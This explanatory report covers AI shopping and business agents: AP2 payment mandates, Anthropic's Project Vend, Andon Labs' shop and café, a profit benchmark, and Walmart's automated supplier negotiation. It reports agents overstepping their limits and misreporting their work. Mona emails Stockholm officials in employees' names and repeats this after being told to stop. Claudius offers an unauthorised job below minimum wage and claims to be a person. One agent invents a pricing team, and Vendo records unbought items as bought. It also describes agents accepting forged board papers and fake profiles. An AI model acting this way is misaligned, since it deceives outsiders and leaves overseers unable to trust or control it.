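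When the user is present, the merchant signs a checkout with the items and the price. The user then sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", AP2's term for a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model. Once the user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs both closed mandates. With this system, Operator could not have paid without Fowler's approval, and the total he approved would have come from the shop rather than the agent.

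When the user is away, the agent signs the final purchase within limits the user has already approved. Suppose a traveller wants a quiet hotel near a conference centre, for three nights at under $200 a night:

1. The agent restates the task and drafts two open mandates. They name one booking site, one card and a maximum payment of $599. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and an expiry time.
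2. The trusted surface displays the mandates. The traveller confirms with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs them with her key, and she leaves.
3. The agent picks a room at $189 a night, or $567 in total. The booking site signs a checkout for that room.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its text that changes if anyone edits it.
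5. The credential provider, such as the bank or digital wallet that holds the card details, checks the signatures and confirms that $567 is within the limit. It then issues a payment token, and the card network may run the same checks.
6. The booking site confirms that the checkout is the one it signed and that the open mandate names it as an allowed seller. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and charges the card. The site and the processor each return a signed receipt.

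If the agent had chosen a room at $230 a night, the $690 total would have failed at step 5, before any money moved. The site could also have asked the traveller to come back and confirm, which AP2 allows when a request doesn't name a specific product.

AP2 also addresses the duplicate orders that Li found when a confirmation went missing. An agent may not reuse an open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous purchase, so it may not retry after a time-out alone. The specification makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, though.

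### When the hotel is wrong

The traveller arrives to find the hotel is above a nightclub and 40 minutes from the conference, so she disputes the charge. Whoever examines the dispute recomputes the hash, verifies the signatures and checks that the receipts match the mandates. If these checks pass, the records are good evidence that she allowed a payment of up to $599 to this site and that the agent spent $567. They contain nothing about noise or distance because the mandate didn't include her wishes about either.

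AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit if a program can evaluate them. A maximum distance from the conference centre would qualify, but it is hard to see how "quiet" could. Even the proof of the price covers only the payment made through the mandate. If the hotel charges another $45 a night at the front desk, the stay costs $234 a night, but the recorded payment is still within the limit.

The mandate may therefore leave this traveller worse off in a dispute. Without it, she could claim that she never authorised the booking, and the site might have little evidence to the contrary because it would not have her signature. That is fair to the hotel, which supplied what the agent ordered, but it means signed mandates help most with purchases outside the user's limits and may make authorised but unwanted ones harder to reverse. AP2 does not specify who wins a dispute or how long anyone must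 keep the records.

The signature on a mandate may also be weaker evidence of the user's consent than it seems. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's. The evidence of consent then depends on trusting that company, which is a problem if the customer blames the company's agent for the mistake. Whoever signs, the agent drafts the mandate, so the signed record can include the agent's misreading of the request unless the user notices it on the screen.

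Mastercard introduced a related standard, Verifiable Intent, with Google in March 2026. Chargeflow describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's authorisation of the agent, the instructions, and the agent's dealings with the merchant. AP2 defines how the parties communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how they store it and check it as evidence. The record could show that the traveller asked for a quiet hotel, if that was in her instructions, but someone would still have to judge whether the hotel was quiet.

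In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which covers eligible agent errors on its US credit cards when a purchase departs from the intent the cardholder confirmed. The agent must be registered with American Express, the company must have received a record of the intent, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. A traveller who wanted somewhere quiet would have a much better claim if the record said so.

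### Who has adopted them

More than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal, Etsy, Revolut and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In May 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed their two standards to joint work at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in.

That list of supporters doesn't show how many purchases use the mandates. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for online shopping, the mandates apply only when both the business and the agent's platform have declared support for them. Chargeflow reports that most consent records still don't reach merchants automatically. Mastercard's separate system of payment tokens for registered agents is further along, and by June 2026 Mastercard had enabled it for all its card issuers in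 Europe. Those tokens can show that an agent was registered and that the cardholder set limits for it, but not, by themselves, that a particular order was within those limits.

An agent with a browser and a saved card can still shop on any ordinary website that does not block it, as Operator did. Mandates would not have helped the person on the gym waitlist either, because the agent cancelled that reservation without making a payment.

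## Buying stock for an office shop in Project Vend

Project Vend is an experiment in which an AI agent nicknamed Claudius runs a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic began it in 2025 with Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems. Claudius chose stock, set prices and reordered for weeks, so it could make the same mistake many times, whereas Operator's mistake with the eggs cost Fowler a single payment.

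### What Claudius could do

The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reproduces part of the agent's prompt. According to the prompt, the agent, Claudius, owned a vending machine and should make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers. Claudius received a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The "machine" was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 during the first phase, which lasted about a month.

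Claudius could search the web for products, email wholesalers, chat with customers on Slack and change the prices at the checkout. It kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler. Claudius's emails did not reach anyone outside the experiment.

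Claudius could therefore set prices almost freely but had very little control over payments. It could give away everything in the fridge, but a person had to place any real order, and Anthropic kept this restriction when it later gave the agent a web browser. Most of the losses came from pricing, so they were authorised but unwanted, like the coffee in the previous section.

### A month of losses

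Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It also refused requests for harmful items. But an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy novelty, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted them prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought a lot of cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

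For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept charging for it after a customer pointed this out. Customers persuaded it to issue discount codes, and then to apply them to prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. The discount lowered the price for nearly everyone, so a drink that cost the shop $2 and was listed at $2.50 would sell below cost, at $1.88. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced that it would drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money over the month, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

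### Costs in view and payment in advance

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. By then the agent also had a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London.

The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. It could also create payment links and collect the money before ordering, so the shop was less likely to be left with a special order nobody would pay for. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes.

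A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports margins above 40% on its stress balls, but the shop's branded hats sold at a loss of about 50%. Across all locations, the business lost heavily in April and May and made a profit every week from October.

Anthropic made many of these changes around the time it upgraded the model, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Some of the improvement had little to do with the agent. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to sell some tungsten cubes at a profit, and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

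### A supervisor with the same blind spots

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from handing out discounts. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it on Slack. In one message, Seymour required its own approval for every financial decision and banned prices with a margin below 50%. In the same message, it gave revenue as $2,649.20 and the gap to a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, about $64 less than the actual gap.

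| Concession to customers | Change after Seymour arrived | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | Part of the price |
| Free items | Down by half | The whole price |
| Refunds | Tripled | The whole price |
| Store credits | Doubled | The price of a later purchase |

A refund costs the shop more than a discount, so a rise in refunds can outweigh a fall in discounts. To take invented figures, 100 discounts of $3 and 10 refunds of $15 a month would cost $450, while 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same size would cost $510. The real effect depends on counts that Anthropic did not publish.

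Seymour, the business's chief executive, refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently. It approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour.

Claudius and Seymour were the same model with different instructions. If training had inclined Claudius to see a refund as a reasonable favour, Seymour had the same inclination despite its different role. Seymour also received the requests from Claudius, which the customer had presumably already persuaded.

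A second check is valuable only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose Claudius accepts 20% of the bad deals customers propose, and a supervisor looking at the same deals would also accept 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 4% get past both. But if the supervisor accepts 80% of the bad deals Claudius accepts, 16% get past both, and the shop is paying for a second agent that adds little.

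Using a different model as the supervisor would probably help, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more than 350 models and found that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge. None of this research involved running a shop, but it gives little reason to expect a second model to make independent mistakes.

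The agents' conversations with each other also made their behavior worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in several companies' offices, found that agents consistently used more grandiose language with each other than with customers. When staff took more than half an hour to respond about some refunds, one supervising agent filled its reasoning with talk of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many useless tasks.

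Ordinary software could have enforced Seymour's margin rule, since the inventory system already held the purchase costs. People provided another independent check. At one of Andon Labs' machines, customers created a Slack profile identical to an employee's and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only profile names, so it had no good way to tell the profiles apart. The trick cost nothing because a person still had to make the final purchase and did not order any MacBooks.

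### The onion contract

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the market price and $0.65.

If onions cost $0.80 in January, the shop would owe the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60, and if they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The shop would never own any onions, so it would be betting that the price would fall, and it would receive no fee for taking the risk. Seymour had chosen $0.65 because it was the middle of one supplier's current price range, which is not a forecast for January. If the price doubled to $1.30, the shop would lose $260.

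Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. Seymour then cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

The Act may not ban contracts of this kind, although Anthropic says it does. The law, published in GovInfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, forbids contracts for the future delivery of onions made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which roughly means an exchange. The maximum fine is $5,000. A private agreement on Slack involves no exchange, and it looks more like a swap because the two sides would only settle a price difference. In a 2011 rule, the US futures regulator, the CFTC, wrote that onion swaps "would seem to be permissible". Other rules on private swaps may still have applied.

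Before agreeing to the deal, neither agent raised the question of whether it was legal. Seymour seems to have accepted the objection as readily as it had accepted the contract. That worked out well here because the person objecting wanted to protect the shop.

### False votes and forged board papers

Other employees got their way by claiming authority they didn't have. Before Seymour started, Claudius held a vote on what to call the new chief executive. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour.

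Claudius also claimed authority it didn't have. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no permission to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum. When another employee pointed this out, Claudius replied that the chief executive would have to approve the hire anyway.

Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop in their newsroom. According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person approved each order, but later Claudius could spend up to $80 an order without approval. It initially insisted it would not buy a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

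The shop's AI agent became easier to persuade once about 70 journalists could message it. One reporter needed about 140 messages to persuade it to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, and it cut prices to zero. It also ordered wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 order limit, so either a person approved that order or the limit did not work. An order limit could not have stopped the giveaways, because setting a price to zero doesn't involve a payment.

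After Seymour ended the free offer, the first reporter produced forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Wilkins writes that Seymour argued for a while before giving in. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* instead reports that both agents accepted the documents without question. Everything became free again, and after three weeks the shop was about $1,000 in debt.

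### Was helpfulness to blame?

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. Developers train an assistant to give people what they ask for, but a shopkeeper often has to refuse. In Anthropic's view, the agents made decisions the way a friend who wants to be nice would.

Andon Labs observed the same tendency in all of its agents, which used models from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. They gave discounts even after being explicitly told not to. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50 store credits for $1 each during a "Happy Hour". A customer asked for 1,000 of them, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credits he was buying. The same promotion offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked the agent whether it could afford this, it contacted Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the Happy Hour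 orders.

The agents also made things up to satisfy the person asking. When an Andon Labs employee asked who made sure prices were fair, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team and then names for its four members. Reminding agents of their profit goal helped, which fits the explanation, since the reminder gave them a reason to refuse.

But helpfulness doesn't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. In phase one, a customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Ordering them would have pleased the customer and made $85, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. The invented Venmo account didn't please anyone either. At the end of March 2025, Claudius also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer, which pleased no one. Anthropic could not fully explain that episode.

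The Decoder suggests that very long chat histories in the newsroom may have overloaded the context window, so that Claudius could no longer follow its own rules. That would fit its change of mind about the PlayStation. Claudius also had no way to verify who had authority, which the false vote and the forged papers exploited. A less obliging agent would have needed a way to check too. Nobody ran the shop with a model trained to be less helpful, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Helpfulness is still the most convincing explanation for the discounts and refunds.

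The customers were also unusual. Andon Labs recorded several attempts a day at each location to trick the agents, mostly by people who work in technology and were doing it for fun. An ordinary office would have fewer such people, but news of a shop selling MacBooks for $5 would spread and could encourage others to try.

The Claude models in these trials are all old now, and Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop and a café. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, as saying that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it "started to become a bit boring". Lichtenberg also describes a newer agent, Vendo, which Andon Labs asked to buy supplies for a Fortune conference in June 2026. About 25 of the magazine's staff tried to trick it, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel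 notepaper that named senior colleagues. But it lost track of several orders among dozens of simultaneous requests and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

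## Running a store, a café and online businesses for profit

In April 2026 Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, put AI agents in charge of two businesses. Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Both agents have to manage staff and stock for months, so an early mistake can still cause trouble weeks later. Neither business has made a profit.

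### What Luna and Mona controlled

According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the San Francisco shop and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open the shop and make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras. Luna told Sherwood News that it also had access to payment, checkout and personnel software.

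Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools when it needed them. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first, but by June, Andon Labs had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the two.

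These mandates are much broader than the one for printer paper, which named the product, the approved suppliers and a maximum price. An agent told only to make a profit can buy almost anything without exceeding its authority, so most of the bad purchases described below were authorised but unwanted.

People still do the physical work. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Felix Carson, a clerk in San Francisco, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The AI, Luna, tracks deliveries and deals with vendors, but Carson sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Carson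 still calls it a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

### Where the money went

The shop's latest balance comes from an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes, and the café's comes from Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) gives a more recent account of the café's sales. Token costs are the fees for the text the model reads and writes.

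| | Andon Market (Luna) | Andon Café (Mona) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) |
| Latest reported balance | $60,000 in September | 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) in June |
| Sales | Revenue far below token costs | Fewer than ten purchases on most days in November; token costs often match or exceed the day's revenue |

Brooks puts the café's original budget lower, at just over $21,000. The table uses the amount shown on a screen in the café.

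Luna's balance fell by $40,000 in about five months. At that rate the remaining $60,000 would last until the following spring, with two years left on the lease. The true loss may be larger, because Andon Labs is probably paying some of the costs separately. Luna hired two full-time workers, whose wages at $20 an hour would come to about $35,000 over those five months. Rent, stock and token costs would take the total well past $40,000, and the shop's revenue seems too small to cover the difference.

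The café started well, taking in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona had sold 300 coffee vouchers for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away, and had charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. If the two-week total includes both deals, they account for more than a quarter of it. Both were good ideas, but they depended on the café being a novelty, and the café still had to supply the 300 coffees.

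Luna described the same problem in *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the shop's second week. It wrote that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and that this curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. The post also mentions consignment deals, in which a shop pays for goods only once it has sold them. Consignment suits an agent that is bad at predicting demand, because the supplier bears the cost of unsold stock.

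Luna was less realistic about profit, which it expected within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary by technews (2026), reports that Andon Labs now attributes the losses at both businesses partly to high rents and wages, and expects better models to make them profitable.

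Andon Labs didn't run a similar shop with a human manager for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the agents caused. Gift shops and cafés often fail under human managers too. Much of the café's money went on one-time setup costs, and with fewer than ten purchases a day, it couldn't afford a human manager either. The purchasing errors are better evidence about the agents because the cause of each one can be traced.

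### Napkins, eggs and canned tomatoes

Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. It bought 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh tomatoes. It also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

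Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, told Brooks that the likely cause was the limited context window. Once old orders drop out of it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This can lead to overbuying even if each order is sensible on its own. A buyer deciding whether to reorder should look at

available stock = stock on hand + stock on order

Suppose the café wants at least 500 napkins, orders 1,000 at a time and waits three days for delivery. On Monday 400 are left, so Mona places an order. On Tuesday 380 are left, but with 1,000 on the way the café doesn't need more. If Monday's order has dropped out of Mona's context window, Mona counts zero napkins on order and buys another 1,000. The same thing happens on Wednesday. Mona follows the rule correctly each time, but the café ends up with three deliveries instead of one.

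Mona also has difficulty getting the first term right. The till records every coffee sold, but not the napkins customers take or the gloves baristas throw away, so sales records don't show how many are left. A human manager would see the boxes piling up in the stockroom, but Mona can't see them and depends on the baristas to report them. If ten customers a day used two napkins each, 6,000 napkins would last 300 days.

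Ordinary software could prevent much of this by keeping a list of open orders and adding it to the model's input before every purchase. Anthropic did much the same with purchase costs in Project Vend.

A better memory would not have prevented the egg order, though. The café had no stove, and Mona either lacked that information or didn't take it into account. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. An equipment list in the prompt might have prevented the mistake.

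Mona's choice of canned tomatoes was a mistake in reasoning. Mona had correctly noticed that fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, and canned ones do keep longer, but they are no use in a fresh sandwich. An agent that is free to choose replacements will sometimes make errors like this. A spending limit probably wouldn't have helped, because canned tomatoes are cheap.

Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes missed the bakeries' daily deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. A language model does nothing until its harness calls it, so if nothing prompts it before the deadline, no order goes out. A scheduled reminder would be a simple remedy.

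The surplus napkins and gloves will keep until someone uses them, but surplus bread is stale by the next day. Mona tried to reverse some of its mistakes, often by sending suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. In the formula for failure exposure, this raises the recovery rate, r, at the supplier's expense.

### After the change of model

By June, Mona was checking the stock much more closely. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that it now counted supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. He suspected the switch to GPT-5.5 was the reason. On the day of the visit, however, Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable.

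This could mean that the new model orders too little, whereas the old one ordered too much. But the café was also nearly out of money by then and had few customers, so even a good manager might have stopped buying pastries. Because the model and the budget changed over the same few months, it's hard to tell from the visit which model is the better buyer.

Other mistakes had more to do with coordination. Mona booked an event for 150 people and did not tell the staff. It also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, but the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. PYMNTS describes a delivery at the same hour, perhaps the same one, for which a barista had to come in on his day off.

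The baristas correct some of Mona's decisions. Grzelczak pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop preparing them early. But when he asked for a sandwich fridge, Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. The café would probably have lost more without staff who notice such problems.

### Emails in employees' names

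Mona also needed permits, and it clearly went beyond its mandate in seeking them. It wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human name. After someone told it to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name.

The emails may have served the café's goal, but nobody had agreed to let Mona write in their name, and the officials were misled about who was asking. The second time was worse because Mona had been explicitly told not to do it. The instruction may have dropped out of the context window, as the old orders did, or Mona may have taken it to cover only the first colleague's name, or may not have followed it. Whatever the reason, telling the agent to stop was not a reliable safeguard.

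Software outside the model could enforce the rule much more reliably. The email system could sign every message as coming from an AI agent and hold back any message that contained an employee's signature. Unlike a correction given in a chat, these checks would work however long ago someone set them up.

Identity checks by the recipient can help too. Mona applied for its outdoor seating permit through a police website that didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that most Swedish adults use. If the site had required it, a person would have had to take part. Mona's application included a sketch of the street outside the café, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

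Willison (2026) objects to the arrangement because the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment. He thinks a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs sees the café as a controlled environment for finding failures before agents operate without oversight. That is a good reason to run such a café, but it doesn't justify leaving out the approval step, at least for messages to public authorities. Andon Labs would still see from the draft that Mona had tried to impersonate someone. As with the cancelled gym reservation, the principal's failure exposure leaves out the harm to outsiders, such as the time a police officer spends on an invented sketch.

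The café has a better record with its own staff. Mona often messages the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden, but the café passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities, according to Fortune (2026).

### The forgotten attendance policy

Luna's best-known lapse also involved memory. It wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no action over the employee's contract.

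Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the employee go, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. SFGate adds that the employee had also left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the shop's card.

Luna could find the policy once someone told it to look, so the policy was still in storage. Luna had no reason to search for it earlier because it was not in the context window. Stored notes only help if something prompts the agent to read them at the right time. The harness could have added the policy to the model's input whenever it recorded a late arrival.

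Andon Labs chose the moment and asked a question that pointed towards dismissal, although press coverage presented this as the first time an AI manager had fired a worker. The agents in Project Vend tended to agree with whoever spoke last, so Luna's recommendation is weak evidence of what it would have decided alone. Left to itself, Luna had left the matter unresolved. According to Stan, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Luna's excessive leniency cost the company some wages. An agent that forgot its policy on warnings and went straight to dismissal would have done more harm, which guaranteed pay and human review are meant to protect staff from.

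### Opening the platform to others

In September 2026 Andon Labs released Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. According to a Russian report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, a person sets the strategy and a lead agent called Andonos divides the work among other models, which have access to email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts. Andon Labs wants to see many more kinds of business run this way than it could set up itself.

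It is also interested in the larger question of whether AI systems can acquire resources in the real world on their own. A profitable agent under human supervision might make goods cheaper, but one with its own aims could use its earnings to pursue them. Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses would increase the risk of accidents, and technews reports that the company wants strong automated monitoring in place first.

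Pion could also make failures more correlated. When Mona forgets an order, one café has too many napkins. If a thousand businesses used Pion and it dropped open orders from the models' input, they could all overbuy in the same week. If Andon Labs noticed the fault, it could then correct it for all of them at once.

### Three days of online business

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, 2026, tests models on running online businesses with no rent or shop staff. Three current models each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make as much profit as possible. All 15 businesses lost money.

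| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything. If an agent spends x dollars and gets back a fraction b of that in sales, its loss is

loss = x × (1 − b)

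As long as b is below 1, every extra dollar spent adds to the loss, so the surest way to score well is to spend very little. An agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have beaten all three models.

Astra may have spent little out of deliberate caution, which a principal might well want. Someone who hands over $1,000 would rather get back $911 than $744 if no customers are coming either way. But an agent could also lose little because it was slow or couldn't get its advertising to work, and the totals don't show which happened.

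Sales are arguably a better measure of ability. Four of Claude's five businesses found at least one paying customer, while none of Astra's five did. Finding one meant setting up a working shop and getting a stranger to trust it within about three days. If the two models were equally good at this, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in 20. The evidence that Astra loses less than Claude is a little weaker. When the ten businesses are ranked by loss, the difference between the models is one that would occur by chance about one time in ten. Claude also had the largest single loss, $503 on Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales.

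The three-day limit probably influenced what the agents chose to sell. Judging by their names, Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow are for customers in a hurry, and Santa Picked Up looks like a business for December. An agent with a year might have picked something that takes longer to build and earns more. Three days is also too short to see whether customers come back or ask for refunds, or whether the agent would forget its own orders, as Mona did.

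Suppose one agent spends $90, sells nothing and stops. Another spends $250 on setup and $250 on advertising, and makes $300 in sales. After three days the first has lost $90 and the second $200, so the first ranks higher. If the second agent then spends another $250 on advertising every three days and makes $300 in sales each time, its loss will shrink to $50 by day 12 and it will rank higher. If it makes only $200 each time, its loss will grow to $350. The three-day result can't show which will happen, because the agent may have found its first customers by luck.

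## Negotiating with suppliers

Walmart has thousands of supplier contracts, and its buyers have time to negotiate only the larger ones. For many of the others, it uses software from Pactum that negotiates automatically within limits Walmart sets in advance. Such limits prevent some of the errors that language models make when they bargain freely, but a mistake in setting them can affect thousands of contracts.

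### Walmart's smaller suppliers

About 20% of a company's suppliers typically receive 80% of its procurement budget, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. The rest usually get a standard contract without negotiation. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand studied negotiation at Harvard before building a chatbot that negotiates, and Walmart was already a customer when Fortune (2021) profiled the company.

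Walmart first used a chatbot to renegotiate contracts with small suppliers in one country, then extended it to mid-sized suppliers and other countries. *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* (Fox Business, 2023) described deals for equipment that Walmart uses rather than goods it sells. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart also lets AI agree on replenishment terms without human approval for low-margin goods it buys often. At the shipping company Maersk, a person still approves the final agreement.

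Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Pactum's agents negotiate payment terms and price discounts for Walmart. In return, suppliers have received earlier payment, better terms if Walmart ends the contract, or a chance to sell more to Walmart.

Pactum said in 2023 that Walmart saved 3% on average, while MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7% to 10%. The higher figure comes from academic researchers who studied dozens of organisations, but they presumably got it from Walmart. Any such figure also depends on the baseline, because it is easier to cut 3% from a price nobody has negotiated for years than from one a good buyer has just agreed.

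Pactum says more than 50 large companies now run $55 billion of spending through its platform. Its *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* reports over 2,500 negotiations at Honeywell, an industrial company, covering more than $500 million of spending. One negotiation saved $65,000 without a buyer taking part. Pactum invites readers to multiply that saving by 2,500, which would give $162.5 million. That is about a third of the spending covered, so the typical saving must be far smaller. Pactum also reports that 80% of the suppliers it contacted for Honeywell engaged with the software, but the share that reached a deal would be more informative.

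Estimates of the share of Walmart suppliers who preferred the software to a human range from 75% (Fox Business) to 82% (Pactum's *Capture savings*). Many of these suppliers had never been able to negotiate with Walmart before, so they may simply have liked being able to make a counter-offer. Walmart and Maersk also had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships during their pilots, according to a teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management.

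### One negotiation from start to finish

According to *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*, Pactum uses conventional rules to calculate offers and make strategic decisions, and language models to personalise messages and look for opportunities to negotiate. Korjus, who wrote it, is Pactum's chief executive, so this is the company's own description.

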